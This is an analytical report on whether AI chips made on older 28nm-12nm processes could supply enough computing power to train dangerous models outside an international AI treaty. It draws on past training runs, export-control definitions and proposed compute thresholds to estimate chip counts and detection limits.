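# Could AI chips made on older manufacturing processes supply militarily useful computing power?

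## What are mature-node chips, and why do they matter for an AI agreement?

Mature-node chips are chips made with older generations of manufacturing technology. The industry calls each generation a process node and names it in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer process, which fits more transistors (the switches that carry out a chip's calculations) into the same area. The most advanced AI chips are made on leading nodes, which are 5nm-class and below. The mature nodes considered here range from 28nm to 12nm. Chipmakers began volume production on them between about 2011 and 2017, and still use them at scale to make chips for cars, industrial machines and household electronics.

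These chips matter because some proposals for an international limit on AI development rely on counting advanced chips. Very few companies can make the newest ones, so inspectors could plausibly track them from factory to data centre. Factories that use older processes are far more common. If a government could convert one of them to make AI hardware without declaring it, and the hardware were good enough, the government could get around a limit that tracked only the newest chips. How far it could do so depends on how much performance is lost by using an older process, and on what the government wants the hardware to do.

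### From wafer to data centre

Engineers design an AI chip for one particular manufacturing process. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, the factory, or fab, supplies a kit with the information needed to design for its process, and designing a cutting-edge AI chip then takes a year or longer. A 5nm design therefore cannot go straight to a 14nm production line. Engineers have to lay it out again with bigger transistors that use more power.

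The fab makes chips on wafers, polished discs of silicon usually 300mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a photomask, develops the pattern, and etches away the material the pattern leaves exposed. Hundreds of such steps build first the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. The finished wafer usually goes to another plant, where machines cut it into rectangular dies. Contamination or a small equipment fault can ruin a die, so the share of dies that work (the yield) strongly affects the cost of each working die.

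The next step is packaging, which once meant little more than a protective case with connectors but now contributes much of an AI chip's performance. Most data-centre AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies joined by vertical wires, right beside the processor die. A package can also combine several small dies, or chiplets, that act together as one larger chip. Hybrid bonding joins dies or wafers face to face through direct copper contacts, which allows far more connections than solder does. The packaged chip goes onto a board, boards go into servers, and servers go into racks. The links that carry data between chips, in a server or across a whole building, are called the interconnect.

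Node names such as "28nm" once referred to a real dimension of the transistor but are now only labels. Transistor design does change within the mature range, however. Down to about 28nm or 22nm, most chipmakers used planar transistors, in which current runs through a flat channel under a control electrode called the gate. As the channel got shorter, the gate controlled the current less effectively, and some leaked through even when the transistor was off. At 16nm and 14nm, the industry moved to the FinFET, whose channel is a thin fin that stands up from the silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. This gives the gate tighter control, which reduces leakage and allows a lower operating voltage. Chips made at 28nm and 14nm are both old by the standards of AI hardware, but an estimate for one does not apply to the other because they use different kinds of transistor.

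### What the hardware has to do

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. Its speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The total work in a job is measured in FLOP. Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, reaches up to 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to the official figure in TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM Could Match* (2025). At that speed, it would complete about 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day. No real job sustains the chip's peak speed, and the share of the peak that a job achieves is called its utilisation.

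Speed figures also need to include the number format used. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 bits therefore mixes the gain from a better process with the gain from lower precision.

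A chip sits idle when it cannot fetch data fast enough, so memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that move between memory and the arithmetic units) can matter more than peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a current AI chip at around 1,000 watts under full load, so performance per watt also limits how many chips a site can run.

How much each of these counts depends on the job:

- **Training** builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, over an enormous body of data. For a large model it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and they have to exchange results constantly, so it leans on all of the above and on the interconnect most of all.
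- **Fine-tuning** takes a model that already exists and adjusts it with a much smaller amount of further training.
- **Inference** means running a finished model to get answers out of it. One answer from a large model takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the chips must hold the weights and read them quickly.

### Where "mature" begins

The term "mature chip" has no agreed definition. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a report on China's chip industry, lists "legacy", "foundational", "trailing edge", "essential" and "mainstream" as other names for the same broad class. It also notes that people in the trade call 28nm the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for so many products. US law uses two cutoffs, each for a different purpose.

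One definition of a mature-node, or "legacy", chip comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Companies that take the money accept limits on expanding in countries of concern, with some exceptions for legacy chips. The *Legacy semiconductor* section of the Code of Federal Regulations defines these to include logic chips of the 28nm generation or older with planar transistors. It excludes chips with FinFET or later transistor designs and chips that use advanced three-dimensional packaging, so a 28nm processor with memory stacked on top doesn't count as legacy.

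The other line comes from US export controls on China, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). These controls restrict supplies to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. A logic chip counts as advanced if it uses non-planar transistors or a node of "16/14 nanometers or less", in the wording of a legal summary on JD Supra. The two tests sort older logic chips as follows.

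| Type of chip | "Legacy" under the CHIPS Act guardrails? | Inside the 2022 control on Chinese logic fabs? |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm planar, ordinary package | Yes | No |
| 28nm planar, stacked with memory | No | No |
| 20nm planar | No | No |
| 22nm FinFET | No | Yes |
| 16nm, 14nm or 12nm FinFET | No | Yes |

A 14nm chip is thus old to an engineer and advanced to an export-control lawyer, and a 20nm planar chip is neither legacy nor controlled by its node. (Separate US rules control the sale of finished chips according to their performance.)

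In a later rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that customers can misstate what a chip will do, and that a fab can struggle to judge performance even from the design file. A fab always knows which process it is running, so the bureau presumes that any logic chip at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip until a trusted designer, fab or packaging company shows otherwise. This test is sensible when the fab cooperates, but inspectors looking for an undeclared fab would have no cooperative owner to ask. The presumption also would not apply to a 28nm planar accelerator.

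### The agreement and the gap in it

The question arises from a possible treaty in which states would agree to limit the training of powerful AI models and let inspectors monitor chip production. One detailed example is the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Such a treaty would probably set a compute threshold and forbid or monitor training runs that use more computing than that. Inspectors could do little to enforce the threshold unless they knew roughly where the world's computing power was.

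The drafters think they could know, because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from versions of its 5nm process, which perhaps two or three plants support. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate HBM. The drafters would have inspectors follow HBM, logic dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and the EUV machines, and they consider the whole chain hard to copy in secret. They worry more about chip factories than about chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, while a state that built up a factory while in the treaty and then left could keep producing chips for many years.

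This account is convincing for leading-node chips, but it becomes weaker for older nodes. Fabs at 28nm and 14nm do not need EUV machines, and their output does not pass through TSMC's 5nm plants. The drafters expect to recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplication circuits, but they say these criteria reflect current designs. An accelerator with ordinary memory would lack the HBM, which is the more visible of the two features. Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, already come from a manufacturing chain separate from the one that serves Nvidia.

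The world also has a lot of older chipmaking capacity. Rhodium Group estimated that China had about 31% of world legacy chip production at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. Counted in the smaller 200mm wafer size, it put planned expansion at about 4 million wafers a month in China and 3.3 million in all other countries combined. Nearly all of this older capacity is for power components, microcontrollers and similar parts. If inspectors treated every such plant as suspect, they would have to monitor a large part of the world's electronics industry, so they need to know which kinds of older plant could produce dangerous chips, and in what quantity.

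### Three things "militarily useful" could mean

Mature-node chips already supply militarily useful computing power in the loosest sense. Rhodium Group points out that fighter jets carry them, and the US Department of Commerce classes some as critical to national security because they work in radiation-intensive environments or serve other specialised military purposes. But "militarily useful computing power" is only an informative phrase when tied to a specific task, and the tasks that governments worry about differ enormously in how much computing they need.

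**Recognition and guidance on board weapons.** A drone that identifies a vehicle, or a missile that navigates by matching terrain, runs a fairly small trained neural network on a chip inside the weapon. The 2022 rule mentions autonomous military systems of this general kind, including those for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. The hardware has to be light, use little power and respond quickly, and one chip or a few may be enough. A treaty that limits large training runs would hardly affect this use.

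**Running or adapting an existing large model.** A military might use a model with openly published or stolen weights for planning, logistics, intelligence analysis or hacking, with or without fine-tuning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) warns that advanced AI could support powerful cyber attacks and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. It justifies controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the grounds that advanced models need memory capacity and bandwidth, and a chip without HBM would be at a disadvantage in both. The computing required grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, so even a modest cluster could handle a small workload.

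**Training a new model with dangerous abilities** is the use that an AI treaty exists to prevent. It takes far more computing power than the other two uses, concentrated in one project. A shortage of chips, electricity or interconnect makes the training run take longer or stops it.

In the US rules, the government is arguing for its own policy. It claims that advanced chips help with all these things but doesn't estimate how much computing any of them needs, so an inspector couldn't use the rules to judge whether a 14nm cluster would be enough. The government also puts heavy weight on simulating nuclear explosions and missiles. That work traditionally relies on 64-bit arithmetic, which low-precision AI accelerators are poorly suited to, and a limit on AI training would not cover it.

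### Two starting positions

Experts start from very different positions on the third use. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) that it is "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips. They estimated that using older AI chips makes overall costs and delays at least ten times greater. But a government may be willing to pay ten times as much, and a model can be dangerous without being cutting-edge, so older chips could still undermine a treaty even if the claim is right about commercial AI companies.

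Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association argues that better chip architecture can make up for an older manufacturing process. In a November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he said that Chinese 14nm logic bonded to 18nm memory could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4nm chips. Khan and Mann also credit design with large gains, equating an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor with 26 years of progress in manufacturing. But Nvidia's chips already have that advantage, so Wei's design would need a further gain. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that it existed. The design would also be "mature" only in the engineer's sense, because its 14nm logic falls under the 2022 export controls and its stacked packaging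 puts it outside the CHIPS Act definition of legacy.

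## What has been trained on 16nm, 14nm and 12nm chips?

Nobody has shown Wei's bonded chip working, but around 2019 and 2020 OpenAI, Google and Baidu trained their largest language models on simpler accelerators from the same range of nodes. These 16nm and 12nm chips were then the best AI hardware a company could get in quantity. Chips made on these nodes can therefore support training runs at least that large.

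### The V100 and the TPU v3

Most of this training ran on two chips. One is Nvidia's V100, a 12nm part according to the hardware site Wccftech. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2019) gives the server version a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s on matrix arithmetic, a maximum power draw of 300 watts, and 16 or 32 GB of HBM that the chip can read at 900 GB per second. Links to neighbouring chips carry 300 GB per second.

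Google's TPU v3, generally reported to be a 16nm chip, nearly matches it on paper. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s and a rated power of 450 watts for the TPU v3, but an average of only 283 watts over four large training runs, including the chip's share of the server's memory, fans and networking. Each core has 16 GiB of memory, and Google joins the chips into pods of 1,024, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the Gopher model from Google's sister company DeepMind.

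These chips were good at AI because of their design as well as their process node. Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, the 16nm P100, had a peak of 19 trillion FLOP/s. The V100 was more than six times as fast on a slightly newer process, mostly because Nvidia had added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. An inspector who knew only that a fab was making "16nm accelerators" therefore couldn't estimate their speed to within a factor of six.

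### The largest runs

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on V100s in a Microsoft data centre. Google and DeepMind trained the other models in the table on TPU v3s. The figures for T5, Switch Transformer, Meena and GPT-3 come from Patterson and colleagues. *LaMDA* (2022) gives the figures for LaMDA, a Google dialogue model. Chip-days are the number of chips multiplied by the days of training, and the Gopher row is an estimate.

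| Model | Chips | Days | Chip-days | Total FLOP | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 10,200 | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 37% |
| Switch Transformer | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 27,600 | 8.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 28% |
| Meena | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 30,700 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 34% |
| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100 (assumed) | 14.8 (calculated) | 148,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 20% |
| LaMDA | 1,024 TPU v3 | 57.7 | 59,100 | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 57% |
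| Gopher | TPU v3, several pods | – | about 157,000 | about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 30% |

The often-repeated figure of 10,000 V100s for training GPT-3 is weakly sourced. Patterson and colleagues inferred it from an Nvidia press release, then used it to calculate a training time of 14.8 days. OpenAI supplied the total computation and the measured speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, so the number of chip-days is reliable. A thousand V100s would have done the same training in about five months.

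The total for Gopher comes from a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The rule works well for GPT-3, where 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text, which gives 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The chip-days for Gopher come from its electricity use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) lists 1,066 MWh, excluding the data centre's 8% overhead for cooling and power distribution. At the TPU v3's average of 283 watts, that is enough to run four full pods for 38 days.

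Google used slightly more computation to train LaMDA than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, but with 40% of the chip-days and about 35% of the energy, on chips with almost the same peak speed. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from better software and how much from the TPU's own network. A verifier who knew only how many chips of this class a site had, and for how long, could be wrong about the total computation by a factor of nearly three.

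Assuming that chips run at peak speed makes the error larger. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated that training GPT-3 used 189 MWh, assuming every V100 ran at its peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s. The figure based on OpenAI's measurements was 1,287 MWh, nearly seven times as much.

These totals exclude the trial runs before the final one, and developers rarely publish how much computing those runs took. Patterson and colleagues mention one search for better model designs in which exploration took about as much computing as the final training, so a project might need twice what the table implies.

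### Memory and mixed hardware

Memory also constrained training on these chips. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) estimates that a model the size of GPT-3 needs 2.1 TB to hold its parameters and the running values that training keeps for each of them. That requires 66 V100s with 32 GB each, before counting the memory needed for intermediate results. Developers therefore had to split their models across chips. For Gopher, DeepMind placed successive groups of layers in different pods and passed results from one pod to the next, a method called pipelining.

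Limited memory affected the design of Baidu's model more directly. Engineers could not easily widen ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a mainly Chinese-language model with 260 billion parameters, because one of its large tables would no longer fit comfortably in a server with eight 32 GB cards. They enlarged a different part of the network instead.

Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on both V100s and Huawei's Ascend 910, a 7nm chip, so its predecessor is a better example of mature-node training. Baidu trained the 10-billion-parameter *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) on 375 billion tokens with only 384 V100s, using about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the same rule of thumb. A few hundred chips were enough for serious work at the time. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) reports that Nvidia's Megatron-LM project reached 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s.

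All the training runs above used FinFET chips. Nvidia sold 28nm accelerators for data centres, the K40 and K80, but released them before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design used by every model in the table. The runs therefore don't establish a minimum for what 28nm planar chips can train.

### The Sunway machine and BaGuaLu

A government planning a hidden fab couldn't send its designs to TSMC, which made the V100. China's new Sunway supercomputer, whose processors were reportedly made on a Chinese 14nm process, is the closest thing to a test of what a state can build without TSMC.

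The machine has 102,400 nodes with one processor each, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a study that used it to model burning fuel. Each processor peaks at 55.3 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a little under half the speed of a V100. Together, the processors have a theoretical peak of 5.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, equal to that of about 45,000 V100s.

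The Sunway machine was designed for scientific simulation rather than language models. Its processors run 16-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need, while a V100 runs it sixteen times as fast. The network also has limited capacity between groups of nodes, with 48 links out for every 256 going in. When all the nodes in a group send data outside it at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal rate. A 14nm machine built for AI could presumably do better on both counts.

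Even so, researchers have run a very large training job on it. BaGuaLu, a software system co-developed by a group at Tsinghua University, splits one model across more than 37 million of the machine's processor cores. With a model of 14.5 trillion parameters, it sustained just over 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit arithmetic for most steps and 32-bit where rounding errors would cause problems. That is about 18% of the machine's peak, close to the share OpenAI got from its V100s. If the machine could sustain that speed on a model like GPT-3, it would finish the training in less than four days.

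The developers also claimed that BaGuaLu could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. This figure is much less informative than the speed, because BaGuaLu trains mixture-of-experts models. These send each token through only a small part of the network, so the parameter count can grow enormously with little increase in computing. Google's GShard model, also a mixture of experts, had 619 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, yet took about one twenty-fourth as much computing to train.

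Accounts differ on whether BaGuaLu was used to train a model with 174 trillion parameters. The original claim was only that the system could train one. *Dive into Big Model Training* lists it among released models, beside GPT and BERT. In the Chinese abstract of their later article, *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues say they trained such a model, but the English abstract uses the weaker word "proposed". The headline results in each case are sizes and speeds, with no test scores for a finished model, and the later article is about engineering problems such as storing data and keeping all the processors equally busy.

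BaGuaLu is therefore best treated as a scaling demonstration. It is good evidence that a state can run one training job on tens of thousands of processors, reportedly 14nm, at a reasonable share of their peak performance, but weak evidence that anyone has kept such a job going through hardware failures and restarts for the weeks it takes to train a useful model. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) is about training on different hardware, more than 10,000 GPUs.

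### How far the floor is from current models

The V100 and TPU v3 runs had advantages that a hidden programme might lack. TSMC's process was mature, Nvidia could buy HBM on the open market, and its customers had software that thousands of engineers had already debugged. A government with a working 14nm line would still have to find the memory and write or adapt the software. Past training runs show that transistors of this generation are good enough for a run of about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but not that every 14nm fab could support one.

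However, the runs stopped at that size because better chips arrived, not because the older ones had reached a limit. In 2017, training the larger version of the original transformer took three and a half days on eight P100s. Three years later, GPT-3 used about 20,000 times as much computing, although the process had moved only from 16nm to 12nm. Nvidia's A100 then had two and a half times the V100's peak performance, and by 2021 Google was installing its next TPU. Companies that could buy the newer chips had little reason to build a bigger cluster of the old ones.

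A government cut off from newer chips would have a reason to do larger training runs on older ones. If OpenAI did have 10,000 V100s and had used them all for a single training run for a year, at the same speed per chip as in GPT-3's training, the run would have used nearly 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 25 times as much as GPT-3.

The largest recent training runs have used far more computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the largest estimate it had published for a recent model. This is about 1,000 times the Gopher run and 1,600 times GPT-3. The Sunway machine would need to run continuously at BaGuaLu's speed for almost 16 years to match it.

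The models were also far weaker than today's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%. Guessing gives 25%, and human experts would get an estimated 89.8%, a level that leading models have since reached. Gopher could name several solutions to Einstein's field equations in conversation, but it answered 5 when asked for 15 times 7. Its developers found that making the model larger helped least with mathematics, logic and common sense, and they doubted that size alone would fix this.

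Those scores reflect the training methods of 2020 and 2021 as well as the chips, and the same chips could do more with better methods. GShard, trained on TPU v3 chips, is some evidence of this, because it translated much better than a conventional model that needed about ten times as much computing to train. A government starting now with V100-class hardware could use the methods researchers have published since then, so it should expect a better model than Gopher from the same amount of computing.

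## How many older chips would a dangerous training run need?

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip and how long the developer is willing to wait:

*chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training)*

A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. GPT-3, Gopher and the other early models compared above averaged close to 35% utilisation. At 35%, a V100 delivers about 44 trillion FLOP/s, or 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP over 100 days. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, twice the size of Gopher's, would therefore need about 2,650 V100s for 100 days.

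The usual unit for comparing different chips is Nvidia's H100, a leading-node accelerator from 2022. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly eight times the V100's peak. These are the chips needed for a 100-day run at 35% utilisation:

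| Size of run (FLOP) | Comparable run | V100s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Half of ERNIE 3.0 | 26 | 3 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Meena | 265 | 33 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Twice Gopher | 2,650 | 330 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 times Gopher | 26,500 | 3,300 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Grok 4 (estimate) | 1.3 million | 167,000 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Twice Grok 4 | 2.6 million | 334,000 |

The H100 can also train in 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, which would halve the figures in the last column. The V100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so one H100 training in 8-bit does the work of about 16 V100s. A newly designed 14nm accelerator could be faster than the V100, and fewer would be needed, in proportion to the speedup. If it reached half the H100's 16-bit speed, about 670 of them would be enough for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

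The number of chips needed depends heavily on how long the run lasts and on utilisation. The next table shows how many V100s a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need. Its two utilisation extremes are the 20% OpenAI got from its V100s with GPT-3 and the 57% Google got from its TPUs with LaMDA.

| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 57% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15,400 | 8,800 | 5,400 |
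| 100 days | 4,600 | 2,650 | 1,600 |
| 1 year | 1,270 | 725 | 445 |
| 2 years | 630 | 360 | 220 |

A government in a hurry and with poor software would need 70 times as many chips as a patient one with excellent software. An inspector who finds 1,000 V100s therefore can't rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without knowing how long the chips have been running.

These counts are closer to minimums than to forecasts. The formula accounts for memory, failed chips and slow links between servers only where they lower utilisation. It also covers only the final run, and trial runs could double the total.

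Even so, mature-node hardware could clearly handle the smaller runs in the first table. BaGuaLu sustained 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on China's Sunway machine. At that rate, the machine would complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under 12 days and one of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months.

### Where proposed agreements would draw the line

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Their draft has some of the lowest limits of any detailed proposal. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require inspectors to approve and monitor any smaller run above 10<sup>22</sup>. For existing models, it would ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The drafters chose a lower figure because the weights of many of these models are already public, so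 a treaty can't stop people using them but might stop people greatly improving them. On the assumptions of the first table, 265 V100s could reach the 10<sup>23</sup> limit.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes a hard cap a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and mandatory reporting from 10<sup>25</sup>. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, uses the same two figures but requires a licence from the lower one, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

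*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is less clear about its limit. It mentions 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a figure that other proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten later listed that figure as the point at which the plan would ban training. Their reading deserves some weight because Koopmanschap helped write both papers.

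| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban begins | V100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, existing models | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 265 |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,650 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10<sup>25</sup> (as later listed) | 26,500 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.6 million |
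| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.6 million |

A mature-node programme would need millions of V100-class chips to break the ban under the two highest limits, and a few hundred under the lowest.

Koopmanschap and Barten also list a limit from *A Narrow Path*, which would cap processing speed at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. If the cap applies to a whole cluster's peak speed, it allows at most 80,000 V100s, which would take about nine years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 35% utilisation. A cluster of slow chips would therefore reach the speed limit long before the limit on total computation.

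Scher and colleagues do something similar with their rule on clusters. They define advanced chips as those made at 28nm or below, which covers every mature node considered here, and would require any group of AI chips bigger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. A cluster is over the limit if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 GB. It takes 127 V100s to match the speed, but only 40 of the 32 GB version to match the memory.

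The memory test greatly lengthens the time a training run would take. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At 35% utilisation, 127 V100s would take nearly six years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 40 would take 18 years, though 40 could still reach 10<sup>22</sup> in about two months. Small unmonitored groups of V100s are therefore too slow to threaten the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, provided nobody joins them together.

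### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

The limits have different purposes. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing for weaker systems. He concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI capable of serious disruption. His cap of 10<sup>27</sup> therefore does not imply that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would be safe or of no use to an army.

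Scher and colleagues want to keep new models below the 2025 frontier. Their limit is just under the amount of computation used to train two capable models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>). They estimated that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Aguirre instead started with a number larger than the total for any training run at the time.

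Proposed limits on training compute have not risen or fallen steadily over time. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, recommended a moratorium on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and argued that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. In 2025, Miotti's new plan set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while MIRI proposed the same 10<sup>24</sup> limit as the 2023 paper. Other proposals would set the ban between these two figures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by an author named Bilge that would reserve runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit those above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

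A lower limit leaves more margin for error but is harder to enforce, because inspectors have to find much smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most undisguised data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and do much worse below that. A 100-day run at MIRI's limit needs 330 H100-equivalents, while one at Aguirre's needs 334,000, which would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. A V100 cluster would also be somewhat easier to find than an H100 cluster of the same speed, because it would draw more power. But 330 is about 30 times smaller than 10,000, which is a large gap for these advantages to close.

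The MIRI team accepts this drawback. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, it acknowledges that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably and that it gave ease of monitoring little weight. That choice makes sense if the danger begins near 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but if it begins at 10<sup>26</sup>, treaty inspectors would spend most of their effort on clusters that don't matter.

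### What size of run is dangerous?

Nobody knows how many older chips a dangerous training run would need, as MIRI acknowledges. The best-established method for predicting the effect of more training is a scaling law, an equation fitted to smaller training runs. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss generally means a better model, but no accepted formula predicts from the loss whether a model can plan a cyber attack or design a weapon. Scaling laws also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

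MIRI therefore calls its own limit a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too little to produce a superintelligence with the methods known before the agreement. A model far less capable than a superintelligence could still be militarily useful, for example by giving real help to a hacking unit. None of the limits above is an estimate of the smallest training run that would worry a defence ministry.

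A government that can download gpt-oss-120B gains little by spending months training something weaker. With 2025 methods, a secret run would need more than about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to be likely to produce a better general model. Performing that much computation would take 13,200 V100s 100 days. Smaller runs could still be worthwhile for a specialised model, or for one trained on secret data.

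The upper end is harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues found too little public data to estimate training compute confidently for many recent models, and the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have disclosed little of what is missing. The 2025 estimate for Grok 4 is the best available indicator of frontier scale, although it is more than a year old. If only frontier models are dangerous, a reasonable starting estimate is about 1.3 million V100s.

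A dangerous training run using 2025 methods would need roughly 13,000 to more than a million V100-class chips. The low end is not much larger than the cluster OpenAI is thought to have used in 2020, while the high end is a hundred times larger.

### How algorithmic progress lowers the count

Both ends of the range fall as researchers find better ways to train. Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the requirement drops by a factor of three each year. If the factor is *g*, a capability that takes an amount of computation *C* to reach today will take *C* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

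Aguirre cites an older estimate of 2.5 for image recognition. MIRI reports, without giving a number, that newer data on AI models suggest a rate much faster than three. The table shows what happens to a Grok 4-sized run at both published rates and at a hypothetical rate of six.

| Years after the 2025 estimate | 2.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (1.3 million V100s) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (1.3 million) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (1.3 million) |
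| 1 | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (529,000) | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> (441,000) | 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> (220,000) |
| 2 | 8.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> (212,000) | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (147,000) | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> (36,700) |
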